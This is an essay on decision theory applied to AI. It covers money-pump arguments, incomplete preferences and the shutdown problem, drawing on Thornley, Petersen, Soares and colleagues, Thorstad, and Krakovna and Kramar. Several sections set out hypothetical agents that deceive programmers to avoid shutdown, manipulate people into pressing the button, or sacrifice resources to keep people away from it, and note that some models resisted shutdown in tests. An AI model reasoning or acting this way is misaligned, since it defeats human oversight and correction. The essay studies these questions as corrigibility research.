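Philosophers use the term "money pump" for a series of offers that drains an agent in this way. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 coin for each swap it likes. It starts with A and 100 coins. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, but only 97 coins. After 33 rounds it has one coin left.

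An agent that knows the offers in advance can escape this pump if the trader leaves after any refusal. It sees that accepting B would eventually leave it with A and 97 coins, so it stops with C and 99 coins. It prefers this to both that outcome and what it started with.

Another series of offers exploits agents that plan ahead. The trader first offers A for one coin. If the agent declines, it can have B for free, and if it declines B, it can have either C or A for free. The agent reasons backwards. At the last step it would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the middle step it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first step it is choosing between B for free and A for one coin, and it pays the coin. It could have had A for free by declining the first two offers and then choosing A.

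Yudkowsky describes a money pump for people who violate independence, as many did in Allais's experiment. In his version, a person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch selects either the certain million or the 90% gamble, and a coin toss then decides whether the person gets what the switch selects or nothing. Before the toss, the two settings amount to a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the person wins the toss, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back, which leaves them with the original setting and two pennies less. Again, someone who foresaw the second payment could refuse to make the first.

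In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson develops arguments of this type for all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The arguments apply to agents who know every offer in advance. He concludes that rational agents ought to satisfy the conditions, which does not imply that machines will.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

An agent that violates completeness has a gap in its preferences. Suppose an AI system that buys for a library can buy an old map in perfect condition (A), the same map with a torn corner (A⁻), or a composer's manuscript (B). It prefers A to A⁻, but has no preference between B and either version of the map. The system can't value A and B equally, because it would then prefer B to A⁻, so A and B are incomparable for it. Many human values seem to leave similar gaps.

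The system may have picked an option arbitrarily, so its choice doesn't rule out a gap in its preferences, though a believer in revealed preference would say it does. To tell a gap from exact equality, we have to improve or worsen one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice.

The system starts with the perfect map, and a dealer offers to exchange it for the manuscript. The system does not prefer the map to the manuscript, so it may accept. The dealer then offers the torn map for the manuscript, and again the system may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with a torn map when it could have kept the perfect one.

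This pump is weaker than the one for cycles, because the library's system never had a positive reason to accept the trades. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, argued in 2023 that an agent with such gaps can protect itself just by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the system has given up the perfect map, it will refuse the torn one and keep the manuscript, which doesn't require it to act against any of its preferences.

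Thornley also showed that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent plans ahead and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If it goes on and Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, and an agent that plans ahead would have taken X at the start because both later options were worse.

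The rule makes an agent's choices depend on its past. A second library system that had the same preferences but had never owned the perfect map could exchange its manuscript for the torn map without breaking the rule. An observer who looked only at the current offer would not understand why the first system refused it and the second accepted.

### What the theorems leave out

Thornley argues more broadly that no theorem establishes the premise on which the coherence argument depends. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey are not about dominated strategies.

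Dutch book arguments show that some agents accept a sure loss, but the arguments concern degrees of belief. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. It will exchange an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails, because it values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. However the coin lands, the agent loses a fifth of an apple. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but it has no bearing on whether the agent can rank apples against manuscripts.

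The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved, comes closest. Suppose a shopkeeper can stock one of three goods, whose value to her depends on the weather:

| Stock | If it rains | If it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 10 |
| Newspapers | 4 | 4 |

If the probability of rain is p, umbrellas are worth 10p on average and sunglasses 10(1 − p). Newspapers are best only if neither figure exceeds 4, so p would have to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible. Newspapers are also dominated, because tossing a coin between umbrellas and sunglasses is worth 5 on average in any weather. If newspapers were worth 6, they would be best for any p between 0.4 and 0.6, and nothing would dominate them. Wald showed that, in general, a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that are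 all above zero.

The theorem, however, starts from numbers that already rank every result. It derives probabilities from them but assumes completeness and transitivity. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility and admits that he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. He also notes that his own examples are reasons to think a theorem should exist, not proofs.

Some readers accused Thornley of quarrelling about the word "theorem". He replied that the premise is false whatever anyone calls it. The readers' objection has some force, because an argument can be convincing without being a theorem, and Gustafsson doesn't present his arguments as theorems. But his arguments rely on assumptions about how agents choose, and his argument for completeness assumes that agents will not follow a rule like Thornley's.

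*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a forum post that responds to Thornley, contains a disproof of one exact version of the claim. A player can pass, or can bet by naming a whole number, and a bet wins unless the player names a particular hidden number. Winning is better than passing, and passing is better than losing. Nothing dominates passing, because every possible bet loses in one case. Yet no expected-utility maximiser would pass. Let G be the amount by which winning is better than passing, and L the amount by which losing is worse. If a number has probability p of being the hidden one, betting on it beats passing when

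(1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently p < G/(G + L).

Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so only finitely many numbers can be too likely to bet on. Even if losing is a million times worse than winning is good, at most about a million numbers are too likely, and any other number is a good bet.

The proof requires infinitely many possible hidden numbers. If the hidden number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, passing does maximise expected utility for a player to whom L is at least nine times G. Real machines only play games with a fixed limit on the number of turns, and the post leaves open whether the claim holds for those games.

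One reader objected that a player who passes is refusing an almost certain win, so avoiding dominated strategies is too low a standard. Another example in the discussion is a woman who turns down her first suitor and then, following Thornley's rule, refuses every later one because none is as good as the first. If being married and being single are incomparable for her, no other strategy dominates hers. Preferences with more gaps rule out fewer plans, so an agent can avoid every dominated strategy and still achieve very little.

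### Petersen's result

Thornley's rule can protect an agent in much larger problems than the library's. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proved a similar result for decision trees of any finite size, including trees with chance events. He replaces transitivity with the weaker assumption that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference.

Petersen's agent follows a rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, it strikes out any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan. It also strikes out any plan exactly equal in value to one it has already struck out. It then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another plan available at an earlier point. In the library example, the torn map fails this last test, and the system can keep either the perfect map or the manuscript.

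Without uncertainty, an agent that uses this rule to plan afresh at every step never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had. The result extends to chance events if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That condition fails when somebody predicts the agent's plans and acts on the prediction. Petersen gives a proof for such cases that covers agents that reason backwards from the end of the tree. These agents need the test about earlier points, because he also shows that backward reasoning without it can leave an agent worse off.

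The agent has to consider whole plans, and twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row already allow more than a million of them. A real machine could only approximate the rule, but a machine built to maximise expected utility would have the same difficulty.

Philosophers also disagree about which gambles an agent with gaps should prefer. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two crates holds the perfect map and which holds the manuscript, and somebody adds £1 to the left crate. The left crate now offers the same chances as the right one, plus an extra pound. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the contents of the two crates are incomparable, so the right crate never holds a worse outcome than the left. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that rationality requires choosing the left crate. The disagreement leaves it somewhat unclear which strategies count as dominated for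 an agent with gaps.

### Acting as if the gaps were closed

An agent may start with incomplete preferences and still behave as if they were complete. Suppose the library's system cares about its maps and its music, and prefers a change only if it is better for one collection and no worse for the other. Each day a dealer offers a swap. Half of the swaps would improve the maps by 10 points and harm the music by 1, and the other half would do the reverse. Refusing every swap is a dominated strategy, because it gains nothing, while accepting them all would improve each collection by an average of 4.5 points a day.

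The system could also accept only the swaps that favour the maps. The maps would then gain 5 points a day and the music would lose 0.5, and no other plan dominates this one either. Every undominated plan in this example fits a fixed weighting of the two collections. Accepting every swap fits equal weights, and accepting only the map swaps fits a weighting in which a point for the maps is worth more than ten points for the music. Whichever of these plans the system picks, an observer could afterwards describe the system as having a utility function.

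Petersen calls the gradual loss of gaps through repeated choice "trammelling", and denies that his rule causes it when the agent knows what might happen. He distinguishes the plans an agent's preferences permit from the one it happens to pick. His example is a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and sets off towards one at random. If it heads for the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay, since it might go to the water if offered the same choice again.

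The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected, in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that this only moves the completion of the preferences to the start. He argued that shutdown safety depends on how the system behaves after it has picked a plan. If its plan is to keep anyone from pressing the shutdown button, it is not safe just because it might have picked another. Petersen agreed that having several permitted plans is not enough for safe shutdown, and pointed out that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

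I think Wentworth is right that someone who watched a single system for long enough could often write down a utility function for it. But the designers could not have derived that function from the preferences they gave the system, and another copy might act on a different function. Designers therefore cannot use the coherence argument to predict which trade-offs such a system will make.

Unexpected offers can close some gaps in a system's preferences. Suppose the library's system exchanged the perfect map for the manuscript, thinking this was its last trade, and a dealer then offered it the torn map. Under the rule it must keep the manuscript, so it behaves as if it preferred the manuscript to the torn map. Petersen proved that this process has a limit, at least in decision trees without chance events. If the system can rank options within classes, such as maps and manuscripts, but never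 across them, it can still choose freely between the best options of the different classes, however many offers arrive.

Options often don't divide so neatly. If a splendid atlas were better than both the manuscript and the torn map, it would be comparable with each of them, even though they were not comparable with each other. Petersen has a weaker result that covers this case, which is that the agent can still choose freely among options that are incomparable with each other and not worse than any other option.

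### Would AI systems avoid exploitation?

The prediction also depends on the premise that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies. The usual argument for this premise is that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and being exploitable makes an agent less competent, so this work should remove the flaws that make exploitation possible. Bales (2023) examines this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. He thinks it has some merit but doesn't justify expecting complete immunity to exploitation.

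Company boards are one of Bales's counterexamples. Two of three directors may prefer X to Y, a different two Y to Z, and another two Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it has cyclic preferences, yet many companies under intense competition make decisions this way. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory than people do. A more intelligent agent can have more complicated preferences, which can conflict in more ways.

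A money pump harms an agent only if it actually happens. A deliberate attacker must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods in question. They could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, which work just as well against an expected-utility maximiser. Bales accepts that ordinary events can cause losses without an attacker, as in the taxi example, but such losses create pressure to remove only the inconsistencies that harm the agent in practice.

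Immunity also has drawbacks. Maximisation takes computation, and making preferences coherent takes work that could have gone into making the system better at, say, financial reasoning. An agent with cyclic preferences that designs its own successor also has a reason not to remove the cycle. Suppose it prefers C to A, and can give the successor consistent preferences only by making it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent regards as paying to be worse off.

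Bales concludes that concerns about exploitation probably push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet, but not necessarily very far. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's predictions, similarly argues that even if incoherent agents are exploitable, it doesn't follow that an AI system will be driven to become coherent. Omohundro acknowledged that real agents can be only approximately rational.

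Bales suggests getting predictions out of the argument by narrowing down the possible utility functions, either by studying current training methods or by arguing that capable systems will have simple utility functions. Both approaches need evidence about AI that the coherence argument was supposed to make unnecessary. In 2026, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* used finance as an example to argue that an agent with preferences about its own actions can in principle compete with one that cares only about profit.

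### Which conditions the argument supports

The case against cycles of strict preference is the strongest. A cycle can leave an agent worse off even if the agent plans ahead and nobody is trying to exploit it, so training may well remove the cycles that matter in practice.

An agent's preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but A and C are incomparable. A trader might persuade it to exchange A for C and then charge it for moving from C to B and from B to A. But it has no reason to make the first exchange, and Petersen's rule requires it to keep A, the only option that is not worse than another. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must satisfy those conditions.

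Completeness has much weaker support. The money pump for completeness works only on agents that accept exchanges they have no reason to make and ignore what they have already turned down. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how advanced AI will behave, but he doesn't defend this view in detail. It might succeed because careful planning can make a system's choices fit a fixed weighting even when its preferences don't contain one, as in the swaps of maps and music.

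Bales finds no money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest argument concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and will pay the same to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it does not suffer a certain loss, though paying may seem foolish. The conflict between the delivery robot's three requirements depended on continuity, and the coherence argument gives the robot's designers no reason to keep that condition.

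## The view that a useful agent with complete preferences will not accept being shut down

Money-pump arguments give little support to completeness, yet one of the most developed impossibility arguments about AI depends on completeness. It concerns the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when people tell it to, doesn't try to prevent or cause that instruction, and otherwise does its job well.

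The view starts from an informal argument about self-preservation. An agent can usually do more for its goal by staying in operation, whether the goal is to prove theorems or to sell shoes. If it understands this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to changes of goal. An agent that wants to sell shoes will sell fewer of them if its programmers make it want to sell hats, so it has a reason to resist the change. It would still have that reason if it learned that the programmers had always meant it to sell hats, because it would judge the change by the number of shoes sold.

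The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this reasoning needs further assumptions. Self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so we need to know all the agent's goals and how much each one counts. The argument needs still more assumptions to show that an agent would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent), because such a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including selling shoes.

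### The search for a suitable utility function

Soares and colleagues asked whether designers could remove the incentive to resist by choosing the right utility function. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

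- shuts down if they press the button;
- has no incentive to prevent a press;
- has no incentive to cause one;
- builds other machines only if those machines also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise does its normal work.

The simplest combination uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10, and there is an even chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone. By deceiving the programmers, the agent could cut that chance to 10%, but the effort would reduce the value of its work to 9. The expected utilities are:

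- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- deceive the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Deceiving the programmers is better for the agent whenever the reward c is below 7.75. A large reward creates the opposite problem. If the agent could raise the chance of a press to 90% for the same loss, perhaps by alarming the programmers, it would do so whenever c was above 10.25. Between these figures it does neither, but this safe range shrinks if the agent loses less by manipulating them. If the loss is 0.1 instead of 1, the range is only from about 9.78 to 10.03. The right reward also changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery and its work becomes worth 20, a reward of 10 is far too small.

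Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method, adapted from work by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, that adjusts the reward to the agent's prospects. Let Uₙ be the normal utility function and Uₛ the one that rewards shutdown. After a press, an agent that took the first action a receives Uₛ plus a correction:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

The correction makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it will no longer give up anything to change the odds of a press, as the deceptive agent did, and it does shut down on command. But the expected utility of each first action a is now E[Uₙ | no press, a], where E stands for the average the agent expects, so the agent chooses as if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button.

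Suppose the agent is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown signal would take slightly longer. The agent won't accept even the smallest delay, however dangerous the machines would be after someone presses the shutdown button. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later included this concern in its definition of the problem, in which shutdown covers the system and any subagents.

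The other problem is that the agent may arrange to be shut down when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails, and nobody else is going to press its shutdown button. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its work went badly, so that people would shut it down.

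Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second problem, but found the first harder to solve. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped every machine at once, and dismantling the building could take days. They concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

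### Leaving the button, preventing a press, or causing one

Failing to find a solution does not prove that none exists. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) instead proves three theorems about which agents will try to influence the shutdown button. These theorems cover more agents than the earlier results because they do not assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose it thinks the chance of a press is 50%, 10% or 90% respectively. The exact numbers don't matter as long as the chance is lowest when it tries to prevent a press and highest when it tries to cause one. The agent shuts down at once if someone presses the button and carries on if nobody does. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, not what happens afterwards in either case.

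Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Option Set Independence: whether it prefers one lottery to another does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do or receive at the next step, and uses the prediction to evaluate its present options.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
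- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: it does not mind if probability moves between prizes it values equally.
- Transitivity: its preferences between lotteries are transitive.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

He also assumes that the agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one.

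An agent might carry on after trying to prevent a press, or carry on after leaving the button alone. These two futures differ only in what the agent did about the button, so by the third and fourth assumptions it values them equally. It also values shutting down equally whichever action it took. So if it prefers carrying on to shutting down after one of the three actions, transitivity implies that it does so after all of them. By Better Chances, it then prefers the action that makes carrying on most likely, which is trying to prevent a press. An agent that prefers shutting down will try to cause a press, by the same reasoning.

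For example, an agent might expect to discover five facts if it carries on and two if it shuts down. If it cares only about the average number of facts it discovers, it values preventing a press of the shutdown button at 4.7, leaving the button alone at 3.5, and causing a press at 2.3.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose building an agent that prefers to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button and do no further harm. But an agent that cannot reach the button may do harm to make somebody else press it, which is the same danger that Soares and colleagues found in large shutdown rewards.

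The first theorem does not assume completeness. If carrying on and shutting down are incomparable for an agent, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

### Why a useful agent will often care about the button

The second theorem is the first to assume completeness, and it also assumes transitivity and Option Set Independence. Thornley's example is an agent trained to discover facts. To be useful, it must prefer discovering more facts to fewer, at least when it compares histories of the same length. Suppose its history can be short, because it shuts down early, or long, and that it can discover from zero to five facts in either case. There are then six histories of each length, and so 36 pairs of one short and one long history.

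Suppose the agent has no preference between a short history with three facts and a long one with two. By completeness, it must value them exactly equally. It prefers three facts to two in a long history, so by transitivity it also prefers the long history with three facts to the short one with three. Any change in the number of facts breaks the tie, so each short history can tie with at most one long history. That allows at most six ties among the 36 pairs. In at least 30 pairs, the agent therefore has a preference about when it shuts down, and the first theorem predicts that it will try to influence the button if it can.

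Designers could try to limit the six ties to pairs in which the agent discovers the same number of facts. Those ties would seldom help, because an agent that runs for longer will usually discover more facts.

The proof fails without completeness. If the agent has a gap between the short history with three facts and the long history with two, adding a fact to the long one need not create a preference. All 36 pairs could be incomparable, even though the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in histories of the same length.

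Thornley admits that his example is more precise than any real agent's preferences would be. His argument requires only that a useful agent has many preferences between histories of the same length, because completeness and transitivity then imply that it also has many preferences between histories of different lengths.

### How patience raises the price

So far, we have assumed that the agent can influence the button without giving anything up. In practice, doing so would take time, energy and computing power, but the third theorem is a reason to doubt that this would deter the agent.

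Suppose the fact-finding agent can discover 50 facts now and none at the next step, or none now and 101 at the next step. Thornley argues that an agent with even modest patience will choose the 101 facts. Suppose also that it does not care whether it shuts down after this step or spends one more step discovering nothing and then shuts down. It is then indifferent between:

- 50 facts now, none at the next step, then shutdown;
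- 50 facts now, then shutdown.

The agent prefers 101 facts at the next step to the first of these, and so by transitivity to the second. It will therefore give up 50 facts now to avoid shutting down before the next step. It can use the resources that would have gone into discovering those facts to keep people away from the button.

How many present facts the agent will give up depends on its patience. If it values a fact at the next step half as much as a fact now, 101 later facts are worth 50.5 present ones, so it will give up as many as 50. If it values a later fact nine tenths as much, it will give up as many as 90, and a perfectly patient agent will give up as many as 100. An agent that values a later fact only one tenth as much will still give up as many as 10.

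The agent will give up less if its efforts only reduce the chance of shutdown. For example, if the agent that counts later facts at half value maximises expected utility, it will give up to about 20 present facts (0.4 × 50.5) to reduce the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%.

The general proof uses completeness to assume that an agent must prefer a longer history to a shorter one, prefer the shorter one, or value them equally. If the agent prefers the longer history, Thornley finds a sacrifice it will make to prevent shutdown. If it prefers the shorter one, he finds a sacrifice it will make to cause shutdown. If it values them equally, he finds both. None of these cases covers an agent that finds the two histories incomparable. The example of the 50 facts doesn't need completeness as a separate assumption, because it stipulates that the agent is indifferent. If the agent instead found those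 options incomparable, it need not be willing to make a sacrifice to avoid shutdown.

Designers could make an agent less patient by rewarding later results less. Thornley considers this promising, but an agent that cares mostly about the next moment can't carry out long projects. Designers who want such projects would have to ensure that influencing the shutdown button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

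### Training an agent not to touch the button

The easiest assumption to give up seems to be that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button. Designers could in principle use a utility function over histories that gives a very low value to every history in which the agent interferes with the button. An agent with this utility function might leave the button alone even though it prefers to stay in operation.

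Thornley thinks designers could not be confident that they had produced such an agent. They might reward it for letting people reach the button and penalise it for blocking their way. But the agent could also prevent a press by persuading people with misleading arguments, installing a decoy button, or making copies of itself that ignore the real button. No simple formula identifies every such act, so the agent may learn a separate aversion to each method used in training and none to a new one. Its aversion to interfering might also be too weak to stop it if, after training, it finds a much greater opportunity than it ever had before.

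Soares and colleagues had a similar concern about adding penalties for deception to a utility function. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would look for methods that the definition of "deception" didn't cover.

Other assumptions seem harder to give up. An agent that violates Backward Induction does not think even one step ahead, and one that violates Better Chances can hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Armstrong's indifference method violates Option Set Independence, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley concludes that our confidence that an agent will leave the button alone can be no higher than our confidence that it violates at least one of the conditions.

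Thornley prefers to drop the assumption of completeness. On the forum LessWrong, where he writes as EJT, he argues that the 2015 search failed because it considered only agents with complete preferences, and that the researchers accepted this restriction because of coherence arguments. If coherence arguments don't establish completeness, his second and third theorems describe a type of agent that designers can choose not to build.

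### What a request changes

Thorstad accepts the first theorem's proof but doubts that the theorem supports fears of existential catastrophe. He distinguishes unconditional preferences from preferences conditional on a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than drop it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent may prefer to keep working when nobody objects and prefer to shut down when asked. Thornley's description of the choice does not mention a request.

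Thorstad identifies two effects of adding one. The first changes the agent's beliefs, because an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose an agent values its work at 100, shutdown at 0 and a catastrophe at minus one million. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, carrying on is worth about 99. If a warning raises the chance to one in a thousand, carrying on is worth about −900, and the agent will prefer to shut down. Work on the off-switch game, in which a machine uses human decisions as evidence about what people want, relies on a similar effect.

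The second effect is on the histories the agent compares. Preventing a button press means disobeying someone only if there was a request. An agent that cares about what people want may therefore object to preventing a press after a request but be indifferent otherwise. Such an agent violates Thornley's third assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A defender of Thornley can answer that the first theorem also covers choices made after a request, because his histories include everything that has happened so far and his lotteries reflect the agent's current beliefs. If the agent still prefers to carry on after the request, and the six conditions still hold, it will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, whereas if the request has made it prefer shutdown, it will try to get the button pressed. Thorstad's version of the problem allows this second behaviour, because he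 sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

The change in beliefs also helps only if the agent gives weight to the danger people are warning it about. If the agent in the example gave human extinction a value of 0, carrying on would still be worth almost 100 after the warning. Thornley makes the related point in his forum comments that accurate information about what people really want is useful to an agent whose goal is to do what they want, but that we can't assume it has this goal, given the difficulty of alignment. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist when they tried to stop it from drugging them.

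Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't do everything we want need not be so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He compares it to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. He thinks we would need to train a special aversion to interfering with the shutdown button only if the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but clearer instructions reduced this.

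This is a good objection to treating the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely, because the theorem doesn't establish what trained agents will prefer. It is weaker against Thornley's claim about design. If a company wants to turn off a wasteful but harmless agent, it cannot rely on the agent's preference for avoiding catastrophe, and would need the agent to prefer complying with the request itself.

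Benavoli and colleagues derive a version of Thornley's result for agents whose utility is the sum of one term that depends on the task and another that depends on shutdown. They show that such an agent can be both useful and reliably open to shutdown only if the value of shutting down depends on what the human has asked for. This supports Thorstad's distinction between the two kinds of preference. But they say this dependence would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of human preferences, which supports Thornley's doubts about training.

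### Which goals training is likely to produce

Thornley's theorems begin with an agent that already has preferences. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers which goals training is likely to give an agent. The paper assumes that the agent learns some reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal, though not necessarily the one its designers used. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit this training. When the coin was later placed somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

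Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get from there to any state it visited in training, so its training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach. Suppose it can stay in any of three rooms and collect that room's reward at every step, and each step's reward counts nine tenths as much as the one before. One reward function gives 10 for shutting down and 0.5 per step in any room. Staying in a room forever is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent shuts down.

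If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the rooms, shutting down is worth only 0.5 and staying in that room is worth 100. We can do this with each room in turn, and all the resulting reward functions fit the training equally well. Counting the original, three of the four reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In general, if the agent can keep returning to any of n states and cares enough about the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 such states, that is at least 99%.

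Krakovna and Kramar turn this proportion into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn each of these reward functions. They call this a simplifying assumption and invite others to relax it. Thorstad argues that this assumption is implausible. A person who finds somebody's albino snake unattended will probably walk away, even if they have never seen one before. Listing many other things they could do with the snake does not make them more likely to steal it. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, so a model that would not steal a garden snake probably would not steal an albino one. Similarly, a system might learn from experience to honour shutdown requests, including ones unlike any in its training.

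*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to the work by Alexander Turner and colleagues on which Krakovna and Kramar build. We can know what an agent would do under most rearrangements of the values it assigns to outcomes and still know little about what it will do with the values it has.

CoinRun itself counts against the assumption of equal likelihood. Many reward functions fitted the agent's training, including ones that would have sent it almost anywhere in a new level, yet it ran to the end of the level. But the agent generalised to the wrong goal, so Thorstad's point about general features doesn't guarantee that a system will learn to honour shutdown requests. It could instead learn to finish its task whenever it can, if both rules led to the same behaviour throughout training.

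## The view that accepted moral principles cannot be combined in one ordering

An agent that honoured every shutdown request would still need an objective while it ran. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that for some tasks no utility function is acceptable, because every complete ranking of the outcomes violates a moral principle that most people accept. He was concerned with systems whose decisions affect who lives, for how long and how well, such as autonomous weapons, software that estimates the risk posed by criminal defendants, and software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests in a hospital.

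Institutions already use numbers for such decisions. Britain's National Health Service assigns a value to each year of life a treatment is expected to save, adjusted for quality of life. The US Environmental Protection Agency prices risks to life by what people will pay to avoid similar risks. Giving every outcome a number also ranks all the outcomes, so a theorem about rankings applies to a government formula as much as to a machine.

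Eckersley took his theorems from population ethics, which asks how to rank outcomes that contain different numbers of people at different levels of welfare. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it, and a life with positive welfare is worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit published the first paradox about such rankings in 1984. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, judges Gustaf Arrhenius's later theorems the most impressive and important in the field.

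### Four conditions that conflict

The simplest theorem that Eckersley borrows from Arrhenius has four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
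- Inequality Aversion: for any group of well-off people, and any two lower levels of welfare, there is a larger group at the lowest level such that moving everyone in both groups to the middle level is at least as good.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one.

Four populations are enough to show the conflict.

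| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 people at 1 | 2,010 | 1.99 |
| Levelled | 1,010 people at 2 | 2,020 | 2 |
| Raised | 1,010 people at 3 | 3,030 | 3 |

We assume that the small population is one of those that Quality describes. Raising its members to 101 and adding 1,000 people at 1 gives the mixed population, which is not worse than the small one, by Dominance Addition. Putting everyone in the mixed population at 2 is at least as good, by Inequality Aversion. (Inequality Aversion requires only that some number of extra people be large enough. For someone who cares little about equality, that number might be a million instead of 1,000, and the proof would still work.) Putting everyone at 3 is better than putting everyone at 2, by Egalitarian Dominance. But a welfare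 of 3 is very low, so the small population is at least as good as the population at 3, by Quality.

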